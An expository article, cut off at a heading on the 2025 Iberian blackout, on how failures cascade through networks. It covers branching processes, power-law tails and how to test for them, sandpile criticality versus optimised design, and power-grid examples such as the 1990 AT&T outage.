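# Cascading failures and heavy-tailed sensitivity in networks of interacting autonomous systems

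## How a failure spreads through a network, and what a heavy tail means

A cascading failure, or cascade, is a chain of failures in which each one makes further ones more likely. Cascades occur in power grids, telephone systems and financial markets, and they can also occur in groups of software agents that react to one another. Many of these networks now consist largely of autonomous systems, meaning machines or programs that choose their own actions based on what they observe. Most disturbances in such a network die out near where they began, but a few spread through nearly all of it. A disturbance that starts a large cascade often looks no different from one that dies out.

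AT&T's US long-distance telephone network had a cascade of this kind on 15 January 1990. *AT&T Crash Statement* (Kemp, 1990) reposts the company's official account. At about 2:30 in the afternoon, a switch in New York had a minor hardware fault and stopped taking new calls for four to six seconds while it recovered. Such pauses were routine, and callers normally didn't notice them. The switch sent its neighbours messages that it was out of service, and a few seconds later it began sending them calls again. But a software update in mid-December had put a flaw into every switch. If two calls from a recovering switch arrived within a hundredth of a second of each other while a neighbour was still updating its record of which switches were working, they damaged the neighbour's data, and its signalling processor shut down to restart. A backup processor took over, but a second pair of calls shut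 that down too. Processors in other switches then began to fail in the same way.

The network had 114 switching stations, and about half of all long-distance calls failed to connect for much of that afternoon and night (Sims, 1990, *A.T.&T. Pinpoints Cause of Phone Disruption*). *All Circuits are Busy Now* (Burke, 1995) puts the number of blocked calls at more than 50 million over nine hours. Traffic was lighter than on a normal Monday. The flaw had been in the switches for a month, through the Christmas rush, without anyone noticing.

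This pattern is called heavy-tailed sensitivity, meaning that the responses to equally small disturbances follow a heavy-tailed distribution, with most negligible and a few enormous. A distribution has a heavy tail when very large events are far more likely than they would be under a bell curve or an exponential. A single failure cannot establish a distribution, but long records of small failures come closer, and electricity companies keep them. In *Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network*, Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2015) took 14 years of data from one North American utility and sorted its 10,942 unplanned line outages by time. They counted a new cascade after a gap of an hour or more, and a new generation within the same cascade after a gap of more than a minute. This gave 6,687 cascades with an average of 1.6 outages each, and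 84% of them stopped at the first generation.

### Thresholds, feedback and the two ways a failure travels

Network theory treats a system as a set of nodes (switches, power stations, programs) connected by links (cables, transmission lines, message channels). The pattern of links is the network's topology. *Systemic Risk in a Unifying Framework for Cascading Processes on Networks* (Lorenz, Battiston and Schweitzer, 2009) describes many kinds of cascade using two numbers for each node, its fragility and its threshold. A node's fragility rises as other nodes fail, and its threshold is the level of load or influence at which it fails or changes its behaviour. A node whose fragility is below its threshold keeps working normally, so a network can absorb many small shocks without visible effect while some of its nodes move closer to failing.

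Whether the shocks add up depends on feedback, the return of a system's output to its input. Negative feedback shrinks a change, the way a thermostat turns the heating down when the room gets too warm. Positive feedback enlarges it, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl. In the AT&T outage, each recovery released a burst of calls that could force more switches to recover. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) gives a slower example: algorithms that predict house prices can influence what people pay, and those prices then feed into the next predictions.

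A failure can spread by shifting load onto other nodes. When a power line fails, the electricity it carried flows along other lines and may overload one of them. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2020) reviews a simple model in which every node can carry its normal load plus a fixed percentage. On networks where a few nodes have most of the links, losing a random node usually starts no cascade, but losing the most heavily loaded node can break up much of the network.

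A failure can shift load to distant parts of a network. In the utility records that Dobson and colleagues analysed, the next generation of outages was on a neighbouring line only 17% of the time. In 23% of cases the same line tripped again, and in the remaining 60% the outages jumped further away. Half of the jumps were longer than 100 miles. Motter and Yang (2017), in *The unfolding and control of network cascades*, regard this as one of the features that distinguish cascades from epidemics, since a flu virus has to pass through the people in between.

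The other route is copying, in which a node changes its behaviour because its neighbours have changed theirs. One node can influence any number of others, because no fixed quantity is being divided among them. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled riots this way, with each person joining once a large enough fraction of the crowd has joined. Watts later applied the same rule to networks. In the textbook example, a crowd of 100 has one person who riots unprompted, another who joins when one person is rioting, another who joins when two are, and so on up to 99. Everybody ends up rioting. If the person who needs one rioter is replaced by somebody who needs two, the riot stops at a single person, although the two crowds are almost identical.

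Different nodes are dangerous depending on which route a failure takes. Lorenz and colleagues ran both rules on the same small network, starting from the failure of its best-connected node. When each node responded to the fraction of its neighbours that had failed, every node went down. When the failed node's load was split evenly among its many neighbours, each received so little that none of them failed. The defences also differ. Spare capacity protects against shifted load, but it did not prevent the AT&T outage, even though the network had capacity to spare on a quiet Monday. That failure was closer to copying, since every switch ran the same faulty program.

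### The branching process

The simplest mathematical model of a cascade leaves out topology and tracks only the number of failures in each stage. Each failure in one stage independently causes a random number of failures in the next, and the average of that number is the branching ratio, λ. *An estimator of propagation of cascading failure* (Dobson, Wierzbicki and colleagues, 2006) applies this model to blackouts, and the same mathematics has long been used to study family trees and epidemics.

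A cascade starts with one failure, and each failure causes λ more on average. If λ is below 1, the mean cascade size is 1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1/(1-λ). This mean is 2 at λ = 0.5, 10 at 0.9, and 100 at 0.99. A network operator will therefore hardly notice if λ rises from 0.5 to 0.6, which increases the mean from 2 to 2.5, but an equal rise from 0.89 to 0.99 makes the average cascade eleven times larger.

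The mean hides most of what happens. Suppose the number of new failures per failure follows a Poisson distribution, the standard choice for counts of independent rare events. Then the chance that a cascade ends with exactly n failures is e^(-λn) (λn)^(n-1) / n!. For large n, Stirling's approximation of n! turns this into a constant times n^(-3/2) × (λe^(1-λ))^n. The bracket is smaller than 1 for every λ except λ = 1, so raising it to the power n eventually makes large cascades exponentially rare. How soon that happens depends on how close λ is to 1:

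| λ | Mean cascade size | Share of cascades that end with the first failure | Size at which the exponential fall-off sets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% | about 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41% | about 190 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37% | about 20,000 |
| 1 | no finite mean | 37% | never |

At the critical point, λ = 1, the bracket equals 1 and only n^(-3/2) is left. This is a power law, a distribution whose density is proportional to x^(-α), here with α = 3/2. More than a third of cascades still end with the first failure, but about 8% reach 100 failures and about 0.8% reach 10,000, so a cascade a hundred times bigger is only ten times rarer. At λ = 0.5, the chance of reaching 100 failures is below one in a billion.

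Just below the critical point, cascade sizes follow a truncated power law, which looks like a power law up to some cutoff and then falls off exponentially. A network's finite size also imposes a cutoff, even at λ = 1. *Self-organized model of cascade spreading* (2010) derives the same exponent of 3/2 for a network model and finds that it holds only for cascades much smaller than the system. Above the critical point, at λ = 1.2, about 69% of cascades die out early and the other 31% grow until they run out of nodes or something stops them. The resulting size distribution has two peaks, as *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020) describes. The branching process cannot be used to determine whether real networks are near λ = 1, or whether their own dynamics bring them there (the hypothesis of self-organised criticality).

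In this model, λ is much easier to measure than the tail. Dobson and colleagues estimate it by dividing the number of failures caused by other failures by the number of failures that had a chance to cause any, excluding the late stages in which a cascade has used up the available nodes. In their tests on simulated cascades, 20 runs were enough to estimate λ with a standard deviation of at most 0.13. Counting large cascades directly would take roughly 1,000 to 10,000 events near the critical point. Estimating λ takes fewer runs because the model assumes that λ stays the same from stage to stage and that failures act independently. Motter and Yang also point out that models of this type do not specify which component fails next or why.

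The model does at least describe what a successful intervention has to achieve. According to the account reposted by Kemp, AT&T's engineers tried their standard repairs without success, then stabilised the network by suspending signalling traffic on the backup links. With fewer messages arriving, a restarting switch was less likely to knock out others, which in the model corresponds to bringing λ below 1.

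### Why averages mislead, and how the largest event grows

The average of past events is a decent guide to future ones under a bell curve, but it may be no guide at all under a power law. The mean is the sum of each size x multiplied by its density x^(-α). If α is 2 or less, that sum keeps growing as larger sizes are included, so the distribution has no finite mean. If α is 3 or less, the distribution has no finite variance, so the usual error bars around an average are meaningless. Any actual record has an average, but, as *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* explains, that average varies enormously from one record to the next. It can look stable for years and then jump because of a single event.

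Real networks are finite, so their mean cascade size is finite too, but the largest possible cascade determines its value. In a branching process at λ = 1, a network with a hundred times as many nodes has a mean cascade about ten times as large. Cascades of 100 to 1,000 failures are rarer than cascades of 10 to 100 but contribute about three times as much total damage, so leaving the rare cases out of a risk assessment omits most of the risk.

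*Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) analysed 211 American blackouts from 1984 to 2002. The average blackout cut off about 254,000 customers and the largest cut off 7.5 million, which is 14% of all the customers affected. The paper estimates the power-law exponent α at 2.3, give or take 0.3, for blackouts above roughly 230,000 customers. For a power law with a lower limit x_min, the mean is x_min × (α-1)/(α-2). The mean large blackout is therefore 2.7 times the lower limit if α is 2.6, but infinite if α is 2.0, and both values are within the margin of error.

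A related rule gives the likely size of the largest event. The chance that one event exceeds size x is (x/x_min)^(-(α-1)). The largest of N events should be roughly the size that one event in N exceeds, so setting this chance equal to 1/N and solving for x shows that the largest event grows as N^(1/(α-1)). With ten times as many events, the largest becomes about 3 times larger if α = 3, about 6 times if α = 2.3, and 100 times if α = 3/2. Under an exponential distribution, it would grow only by a fixed amount. Two years without a serious cascade are therefore little evidence about a network's next twenty. The rule stops working once the predicted largest event approaches the size of the network.

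Researchers have begun to apply the rule to AI systems. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (2026) reports that the largest coordination cascade among language-model agents grew with an exponent of 0.85, compared with a predicted 0.82. However, the paper used the number of agents as N, rather than the number of events.

### How to test for a power law

This arithmetic depends on the tail being a power law and on α being right. For a long time, researchers usually tested for a power law by plotting how often each size occurs, with both axes logarithmic. On such a plot, x^(-α) is a straight line with slope -α, so they looked for a line and estimated α from its slope.

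A straight line on logarithmic axes is weak evidence of a power law, because other distributions also look straight over the range that most data cover. Clauset and colleagues drew 100 values each from a power law, an exponential and a log-normal (a distribution in which the quantity's logarithm follows a bell curve), and all three looked roughly like lines. The slope of the fitted line is also an unreliable estimate of α. On 10,000 artificial data points with a true α of 2.5, fitting a line to an ordinary histogram gave 1.39 with a stated error of 0.05, and nothing in the output would have alerted the user to the mistake. An error of that size would make a distribution with a finite mean appear to have an infinite one.

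Their replacement begins with maximum likelihood, which picks the α that makes the observed data most probable. For continuous data, the estimate is α = 1 + n / Σ ln(x_i/x_min), where n is the number of events at or above x_min. On the same artificial data, this formula gave 2.50.

The formula needs a value for x_min, the lower cutoff, because hardly anything follows a power law all the way down to the smallest events. Ordinary small events distort the estimate if the cutoff is too low, and too little data remains if it is too high. Clauset and colleagues fit a power law above each candidate cutoff and keep the cutoff with the smallest Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the fitted and observed cumulative curves.

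Even the best-fitting power law may fit the data poorly. The next step is therefore to generate a few thousand artificial data sets from the fitted power law, fit a new power law to each, and count how many deviate from their own fits by more than the real data do. If 10% or fewer do, the test rules out the power law. Otherwise, a likelihood ratio compares how probable the data are under the power law with how probable they are under a log-normal or a truncated power law. A significance test then indicates whether the difference could be due to chance.

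Of 24 data sets that people had described as power laws, seven failed the test. Seventeen passed, but only one, the frequency of words in *Moby Dick*, fitted a power law well and had no plausible alternative. The log-normal could be ruled out in only one case, and for nearly a dozen data sets a truncated power law was clearly better than a pure one. The blackouts passed the test, but only 59 of the 211 were above the cutoff, too few to distinguish a power law from a log-normal or even to rule out an exponential with confidence.

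The recipe can reject a power law even on data simulated from one, as Corral, Deluca and Ferrer-i-Cancho (2012) note in *A practical recipe to fit discrete power-law distributions*. They propose a simpler way to choose the lower cutoff. The problem seems to lie more in the choice of cutoff than in maximum likelihood itself.

An engineer who only needs to know that large cascades are much more common than a bell curve would suggest can call the distribution "heavy-tailed" without settling its exact form. The exact form matters for extrapolating to a cascade ten times larger than any on record, because curves that agree over the observed range can give very different answers beyond it. It also matters for inferring from the shape of the distribution that a network is near a critical point.

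### Who observes, who decides

The size of a cascade also depends on the control architecture, which determines what each unit observes and decides, and which other units it communicates with. In centralised control, one supervisor receives measurements from every unit and sends back commands. *Holonic Graceful Transitions Across Centralized, Decentralized, Distributed, and Local Control* (2026) describes this arrangement for small power sources on a local grid. In hierarchical control, a supervisory layer sets targets and local controllers work out how to meet them, much as a head office sets each shop's monthly budget and leaves daily spending to the manager. *A Hierarchical Optimization Architecture for Large-Scale Power Networks* (2020) proposes this for grids with too many devices for one computer to manage.

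*Control and Energy Management System in Microgrids* (2017) distinguishes the remaining two types, decentralised and distributed control, by whether units share information. In decentralised control, each unit acts only on its own measurements, like a radiator valve that responds to the temperature of its own room. In distributed control, units also exchange messages with their neighbours and no unit is in charge of all the others, as when four people carry a piano downstairs and call out to each other.

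A central controller with full information can in principle find the best response for the whole network. Motter and Yang note that controllers with only local information find locally good responses, but with less computation. *A general partitioning strategy for non-centralized control* (Riccardi, Laurenti and De Schutter, 2025) describes the centralised approach as often unsuitable for large networks because of computation, communication delays, operational constraints and privacy. A cascade may also spread faster than a central controller can respond. Exchanging messages with neighbours recovers some of what local control loses. In power-grid frequency control, according to *Gather-and-broadcast frequency control in power systems* (2016), controllers that average with one another tolerate measurement errors that purely local ones do not. The same paper warns that two-way links between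 units may be more exposed to faults and security breaches than one-way broadcasts from a centre. AT&T's switches tracked one another's status through such two-way links, and the calls announcing a switch's recovery brought down its neighbours.

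## The sandpile and the managed forest: two explanations of power-law cascades

A branching process produces a power law only at λ = 1, and nothing in the model explains why a real network would have exactly that value. Physicists usually bring a system to a critical point by adjusting something from outside, such as the temperature of a magnet, and a small error in the setting moves the system off that point. Researchers have proposed two explanations for how power-law cascades could be common anyway. According to self-organised criticality, a slowly loaded system moves to the critical point without anyone adjusting it. According to highly optimised tolerance, power-law losses are a side effect of designing a system well for the hazards its designer expects, and the system need not be near a critical point.

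### The rules of the sandpile

Self-organised criticality dates from Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld's *Self-Organized Criticality* (1987). The three physicists wanted to explain 1/f noise, a slow flicker that turns up in signals as different as the current through a resistor and the flow of the Nile. The noise has since dropped out of the theory, but the toy sandpile they introduced is still its standard example. Watkins, Pruessner and colleagues (2015), in *25 Years of Self-Organized Criticality*, give its rules for a square grid:

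1. Drop one grain on a site chosen at random.
2. Any site with more than three grains topples. It loses four grains, and each of its four neighbours gains one.
3. A site at the edge has fewer than four neighbours, and the grains it sends outward leave the grid for good.
4. When no site has more than three grains, drop the next one.

The number at each site is strictly a slope rather than a height, but "grains" is the usual shorthand. The topplings that follow from one grain form an avalanche, the sandpile's version of a cascade, and the cascade size is the number of topplings.

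A grid of nine sites is enough to follow one avalanche by hand. Suppose it holds 17 grains and the next one lands in the centre:

| | Before | Grain lands | Centre topples | Top and left sites topple | Corner topples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 2 3 1 | 2 3 1 | 2 4 1 | 4 0 2 | 0 1 2 |
| Middle row | 3 3 2 | 3 4 2 | 4 0 3 | 0 2 3 | 1 2 3 |
| Bottom row | 1 2 0 | 1 2 0 | 1 3 0 | 2 3 0 | 2 3 0 |

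The centre goes from three grains to four and topples. This pushes the sites above it and to its left over the threshold. When they topple, each adds a grain to the top left corner, which had two, so the corner topples as well. The avalanche has size four, with four grains falling off the edge and 14 remaining. It makes no difference which of two overloaded sites topples first, which is why the model is also called the Abelian sandpile.

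If the grain had landed on either of the other two sites with three grains, the same four sites would have toppled. If it had landed on any of the remaining six sites, none would have toppled, even though the disturbance would still have been one grain.

### How the pile reaches its critical point

On an empty grid, the first grains just accumulate. A site that topples early on rarely has a neighbour with three grains, so λ is far below 1. Small avalanches in the middle lose no sand, so the average load slowly rises and avalanches travel further. If the grid becomes too full, an avalanche runs all the way across and pours sand off the edges, which lowers the average load again. Watkins and colleagues describe this negative feedback as the mechanism that many researchers consider central to the theory, but add that simulations suggest the details are more complicated.

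The pile should settle at λ = 1 because, in the steady state, one grain must leave on average for each grain that arrives. *Controlling Self-Organizing Dynamics on Networks Using Models that Self-Organize* (Noël, Brummitt and D'Souza, 2013) studies a sandpile on a network in which every node has three links and topples when it holds three grains, sending one along each link. Each moving grain has a small probability ε of vanishing, which replaces the loss at the edges. One toppling therefore removes 3ε grains on average, and removing one grain takes an average of 1/(3ε) topplings. The mean cascade size is thus 6.7 topplings per added grain if one moving grain in 20 vanishes, and 333 if one in 1,000 does. As ε approaches zero, this mean grows without limit, which can happen in a branching process that stays below the critical point only if λ approaches 1. The balance between arriving and departing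 grains therefore brings λ toward 1 without anyone setting it.

The argument depends on thresholds, losses and slow loading. Without thresholds, sand would spread out smoothly, like heat through a metal bar, and there would be no avalanches. Without losses, the grid would fill until an avalanche started that never stopped. Loading has to be slow because avalanches merge into a continuous flow if new grains land while one is still running. Some physicists object that slow loading is a hidden form of tuning, since someone has to wait for every avalanche to finish before adding a grain. Watkins and colleagues report that the two sides of this debate called that person a "babysitter" and a "farmer".

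At the critical point, sites on a large square grid hold an average of 17/8, or 2.125, grains. Each can hold three without toppling, so many have room for another grain. In a one-dimensional pile, a single row of sites, almost every site does end up at its limit, but this is a trivial special case in which each new grain slides to the end.

It is still partly unclear how large avalanches arise. Hoffmann (2018), in *Impact of Network Topology on Self-Organized Criticality*, reports that most sites inside an avalanche return to their previous state. This makes sense for a site deep inside, which loses four grains when it topples and gets four back if each of its neighbours topples once. The avalanche therefore leaves a cluster of sites that is ready to topple again. Hoffmann suspects that the formation of these clusters drives self-organised criticality, but regards the general mechanism as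 unknown.

### Sandpiles on networks with hubs

Every site inside a square grid has four neighbours, but many real networks have a few hubs with thousands of links. In *Sandpile on scale-free networks* (2003), Goh, Lee and colleagues ran the sandpile on networks of a million nodes in which the share of nodes with k links falls off as k^(-γ), so a smaller γ means bigger hubs. A node with k links topples when it holds k grains, sending one to each neighbour. One in 10,000 moving grains vanishes.

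The pile stays at the critical point even with hubs. A node with k links that has not yet toppled is about equally likely to hold any number of grains from 0 to k-1, so an arriving grain topples it with probability 1/k. A toppling node sends out k grains, so each arriving grain leads on average to k × 1/k = 1 more, whatever k is.

The exponent α of the power law does change with γ. When γ is above 3, the hubs are relatively small and α is 3/2, as in the ordinary branching process. When γ is between 2 and 3, α = γ/(γ-1). At γ = 2.2 this formula gives 1.83, while the simulations gave 1.95, a gap that Goh and colleagues attribute to the finite size of their networks. Large hubs make the network safer by making large cascades rarer. With α = 1.83, cascades at least 100 times bigger are 46 times rarer, compared with 10 times rarer at α = 3/2.

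This seems to conflict with the load model that Valdez and colleagues review, where losing the busiest node can break up much of the network, but the two models give hubs different capacities. In the sandpile, a hub with 1,000 links can store 999 grains, so it stops most of the cascades that reach it. When Goh and colleagues let nearly every node topple at two grains, regardless of how many links it had, α returned to 3/2 for every value of γ.

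### The managed forest

In 1999 the physicist Jean Carlson and the systems engineer John Doyle proposed a theory for systems that, unlike the sandpile, were designed or were shaped by natural selection to similar effect. Their example in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* is a forest on a grid of 32 by 32 sites, each either planted or bare. A spark that hits a tree burns it and every tree connected to it, and bare sites stop the fire. The forester knows from past fires how likely a spark is at each site and wants to keep as many trees standing as possible on average.

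In a sparse, randomly planted forest, the trees stand in small separate clumps, and a fire burns very little. At a critical density the clumps join into one that spans the forest, and beyond that density, additional trees mostly add fuel. The best density for random planting is therefore close to the critical point, where the forest has clumps of all sizes.

A forester who plans can do better by leaving lines of bare sites as firebreaks. In one version, a computer planted trees one at a time, always at the site that most increased the expected yield. Nothing special happened as the forest passed the critical density, and in the final layout an average fire left more than 90% of the grid covered in trees. The forest consisted of compact patches, small where sparks were common and large where they were rare. The fire sizes had a power-law tail, even though the likelihood of a spark fell off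 across the forest like the tail of a bell curve.

### Deriving the power law from a limited budget

In *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, Manning, Carlson and Doyle give a derivation that does not require a map. They sort hazards into types. Type i occurs with probability p_i and causes a loss l_i, and the designer spends resources r_i on containing it. The designer wants to minimize the expected loss Σ p_i l_i while keeping total resources within a fixed budget R.

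The model assumes that the loss l shrinks as resources r grow, following l = r^(-β) if constants are ignored. In a forest, geometry determines β. Doubling the number of evenly spaced firebreaks in both directions halves the length and width of every patch, which reduces its area to a quarter, so β = 2. For a single row of trees, β = 1.

At the best allocation, moving a little of the budget from one hazard to another cannot reduce the expected loss. An extra unit of resources must therefore save the same amount wherever the designer spends it. For type i, the saving is the rate at which p_i r_i^(-β) falls as r_i increases, which is β p_i r_i^(-(β+1)). The rest is algebra:

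- Setting this saving equal to the same constant for every hazard gives r_i proportional to p_i^(1/(1+β)).
- Putting that into l = r^(-β) gives l_i proportional to p_i^(-β/(1+β)).
- Solving for the probability gives p proportional to l^(-(1+1/β)).

With β = 2, a hazard that is 1,000 times rarer than another gets a tenth of the resources and does 100 times the damage when it occurs. This allocation is reasonable because adding a firebreak where fires rarely start would mean taking one from a place where they start often.

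The exponent for β = 2 is 3/2, the same as for a critical branching process, so we cannot use a measured α of 3/2 to choose between the theories.

The formula links the probability of each type of hazard to its loss. Deriving a curve of recorded losses from it means adding up the types, and the usual rules for adding up a power law apply only if the types are closely spaced in size. Manning and colleagues suggest that real records often meet this condition because they mix data from many systems or many years. The curve also depends on how dense the firebreaks are. In the one-dimensional forest that Manning and colleagues solve, the chance of a fire of at least size l falls as l^(-2) among the smallest fires, where firebreaks are dense, but only as l^(-1) among the largest. In two dimensions, the version with sparse firebreaks gives l^(-1/2), which agrees with records of real forest fires.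 An earlier version, with dense firebreaks everywhere, gave l^(-3/2), which does not match those records.

*Re-inventing Willis* objects that the theory produces a power law only because it assumes two power laws to begin with, one of which relates losses to resources. For a forest, the objection seems weak to the extent that geometry determines β. It is stronger for systems without an obvious geometry, where someone would have to measure how fast losses fall as resources increase.

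### Layout, rare hazards and redesign

The two theories predict different internal structures. A self-organised critical system can have any arrangement with the right average load, and its clusters are irregular and look similar at every scale. The planned forest has straight barriers and compact cells, and the layout of its firebreaks closely matches where the forester expects sparks. The planned forest's power law also holds over a range of densities rather than only at one.

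The two explanations also make different predictions about rare hazards. In a randomly planted forest, the distribution of fire sizes is the same wherever sparks tend to land. A planned forest is much safer as long as the sparks follow the expected pattern. Carlson and Doyle find that if a forest laid out for sparks that follow a bell curve gets them evenly across its whole area instead, the frequency of fires rises in proportion to their size, so large fires become more common than small ones. A single tree growing in a firebreak can also join two patches. Carlson and Doyle (2002), in *Complexity and robustness*, call such systems "robust yet fragile". *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) compares them to an organism that copes with large changes in its surroundings but dies when a microbe damages the mechanisms it uses to cope.

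Carlson and Doyle view computer networks as robust to the loss of a router but extremely sensitive to software bugs. The AT&T outage of 1990 fits that description well.

Redesigning the sandpile is likely to help little. Raising every site's threshold by two grains lets the pile hold more sand, but once it has filled up, the avalanches are exactly as before. In the planned forest, a bigger budget does reduce losses. With β = 2, doubling the budget cuts every loss to roughly a quarter of its size, although the exponent stays the same. To change the exponent, the designer has to optimize for something other than the smallest expected loss.

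*Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* (Newman, Girvan and Farmer, 2002) studies a forester who especially wants to avoid large losses. Minimising the expected loss treats one fire that burns 1,000 trees as no worse than 1,000 fires that burn one tree each. Few people feel that way about disasters, and gamblers who maximise their expected winnings eventually go bankrupt. The forester in the paper therefore maximises the expected value of (1-s)^a / a, where s is the share of the forest that burns. With a = 1, this is the same as minimising the expected loss, and with a negative a, losing the whole forest is infinitely bad.

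A risk-averse forester's design cuts off the tail of the fire-size distribution, and on a grid of 128 by 128 sites it kept almost as much forest as the original design. The original kept 90.4% on average, compared with 90.0% for the risk-averse design at a = -3 and 88.8% at a = -5. In the strongly risk-averse case, fire sizes followed the power law over only about the lowest 20% of their range, and no fire burned the whole forest. Newman and colleagues expect the smaller patches to limit the damage from planning errors as well, though they did not test this, and they warn that risk aversion could reduce the amount of forest kept by more in other models.

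A milder kind of risk aversion makes the power law steeper without cutting it off. If damage grows as l^q instead of l, the derivation gives p proportional to l^(-(q+1/β)), a general form that *Re-inventing Willis* also derives. With β = 2, counting the square of each loss raises the exponent from the risk-neutral 3/2 to 5/2, which changes the mean loss from infinite to finite.

### Attempts to control the sandpile

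An outsider can interfere with a sandpile even though the sandpile has no budget to reallocate. In the model of Noël and colleagues, a controller can only influence where each new grain lands. A node is full when it holds two grains, and a grain that lands on a full node starts a cascade. The controller sets μ, the probability that a new grain lands on a full node. Setting μ high is like using explosives to set off small avalanches so that snow does not build up, while setting it low is like putting out every forest fire as soon as it starts.

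The simulation had a million nodes, and one in 20 moving grains vanished. When the controller made 99% of the grains trigger a cascade, large cascades were rarer than in the uncontrolled pile and small ones were more common. When it let only 5% of the grains trigger one, cascades were rare, but the distribution of their sizes had a much heavier tail.

This happens because the pile still has to lose one grain for each one that arrives, so the average stays at 6.7 topplings per grain whatever the controller does. The average cascade has 6.7 topplings if nearly every grain starts one, but 133 if only one grain in 20 does. Their formula for the settled pile implies a branching ratio of about 0.79 with frequent triggering and 0.99 with strong suppression. Suppressing cascades therefore brings the pile closer to the critical point, which it reaches as μ goes to zero.

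Whether triggering cascades is worthwhile depends on how damage grows with cascade size. If damage were proportional to the number of topplings, total damage would be the same for every μ, and the controller would have no reason to give up quiet periods by triggering cascades. If large cascades do disproportionately more damage, an intermediate μ is usually best. In one of their calculations, the damage per toppling rose from 0.03 to 0.5 once a cascade passed 1,000 topplings, and each quiet step added a benefit of 1. The best policy was to start a cascade with 37.5% of the grains. The method is limited because μ cannot exceed 1, so a pile that loses sand very slowly will have large cascades even if the controller triggers one every time.

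Physics World's *Physicists get to grips with complex systems* (2013) collected reactions from other researchers. Alessandro Vespignani said that specialists already knew about the effect but that the formal treatment was new. Frank Schweitzer pointed out that in real systems people often cannot control where a cascade starts, and that it is easier to change the connections or the capacity of the nodes. Noël agreed that it was hard to extrapolate from such a simple model to the real world.

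Hoffmann and Payton changed capacities instead, in *Suppressing cascades in a self-organized-critical model with non-contiguous spread of failures* (2014). Their model is an electricity network whose lines break and get repaired. Upgrading random lines, much like preventive maintenance, suppressed the self-organised criticality, and so did giving each broken line a new random breaking point. Both policies seem to work by preventing the build-up of large groups of lines that are close to failure and go down together. Since the policies act on the lines themselves, an operator would not need to know where the next failure will start.

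Delaying the failure of overloaded nodes is riskier. In *Controlling the self-organizing dynamics in a sandpile model on complex networks*, nodes can tolerate a failure and actively shed load, but may be damaged in the process. Large cascades become rarer if the shedding outweighs the damage and more common if it does not. Above a certain probability of damage, the total cost rises no matter how well the nodes shed load. Physicists also still study the original grid, as in *Optimal local interventions in the two-dimensional Abelian sandpile model* (2026) and *Controlling avalanche sizes in the Abelian sandpile model* (2026).

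### Objections to finding self-organised criticality everywhere

These experiments are useful in practice only if real networks behave like the sandpile model, and there is little evidence that they do. Watkins and colleagues report that laboratory experiments failed to find a robust power law even in real sand, though piles of rice came closer. Decades of simulations have not settled how avalanche sizes scale in the model itself. A well-known forest-fire model from the self-organised criticality literature, different from Carlson and Doyle's, turned out not to have the expected scaling. The clearest example of that scaling is the Manna model, a sandpile variant in which toppling grains go to randomly chosen neighbours.

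A more basic complaint is that once researchers accept self-organised criticality as the explanation of power laws, they can count every new power law as an instance of it, and then count the instances as evidence for the theory. Watkins and colleagues say this confuses the explanation with what it was supposed to explain. Bak and his co-authors used the distribution of avalanche sizes as a stand-in for correlations between distant parts of the system and between distant times, which are harder to measure. This stand-in can mislead, because some sandpiles in which grains move in only one direction have power-law avalanches but no correlations in space.

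Watkins and colleagues therefore ask for three kinds of evidence before calling a system self-organized critical: scaling whose cutoff depends on the size of the system, power-law correlations in space and time, and signs that the system tunes itself. A list of event sizes from one network provides none of these. Tests by Clauset and colleagues showed that many such lists do not even establish a power law.

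Doyle goes further, telling Physics World that neither nature nor technology offers a plausible example of self-organised criticality, and that the power laws people cite are mostly products of poor data analysis. He co-authored the rival theory, so he is hardly neutral. But Watkins and colleagues, who defend the core idea, also say that the only unambiguous evidence for it comes from computer models. They still think it likely that some systems tune themselves to a critical point, but they reject the idea that every power law is a sign of this.

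Carlson and Doyle suggest testing for the role of design without using the exponent, by replacing carefully arranged parts of a system with more random ones. If the system's behaviour changes radically, design was probably responsible for the original behaviour. For example, water in a straight, smooth pipe can flow without turbulence at 100 times the Reynolds number (a measure of how strongly a flow tends towards turbulence) at which it becomes turbulent in a rough, twisted pipe, but a little roughness on the wall is enough to prevent this. Researchers cannot randomly rewire a national power grid, so the argument about blackouts has relied on outage records and simulations.

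## Blackouts on power grids

A high-voltage grid links power stations to towns by many routes, and electricity divides among them according to the electrical properties of each line. Operators control how much each station produces, but they mostly cannot control which lines the power takes. When a line goes out of service, the power it carried moves almost instantly to other lines, some of them far away.

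Each line has protective relays, which measure current and voltage at the ends of the line and disconnect it if the readings leave a set range. This decentralised control protects equipment well, since a line carrying too much current overheats and may sag into a tree. But a relay has no information about where the power will go next, so disconnecting one overloaded line can overload several others.

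Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart (2020), in *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids*, give an example small enough to follow by hand. Suppose a city uses 240 megawatts (MW). It generates 60 MW itself and gets 36 MW from each of five power stations. Four of the stations have a direct line to the city, and the fifth, further out, has a line to each of those four. Each direct line carries 45 MW and can take 50. Each outer line carries 9 MW and can take 10. Then one direct line fails:

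1. The station at its end still produces 36 MW, and the only way out is an outer line that can take 10. That line trips and leaves the station isolated.
2. The fifth station now has three lines for its 36 MW. At 12 MW each they are over their limit, and they trip as well.
3. The three remaining stations deliver 36 MW each over their direct lines, which is well within the limit. The city has lost 72 MW, or 30% of its supply.

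Every line in this example started at 90% of its limit. At 70%, each station would send 28 MW, the three outer lines would carry 9.3 MW each in the second step, and the cascade would stop with a loss of 28 MW.

Grid operators guard against cascading blackouts with the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to survive the loss of any single component but does not cover the failures that may follow. Dobson, Carreras and colleagues point out in *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts* (2007) that large blackouts tend to consist of unlikely failures, because engineers have already designed for the likely ones. For example, some relays have hidden faults that only show up when a neighbouring line trips.

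### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

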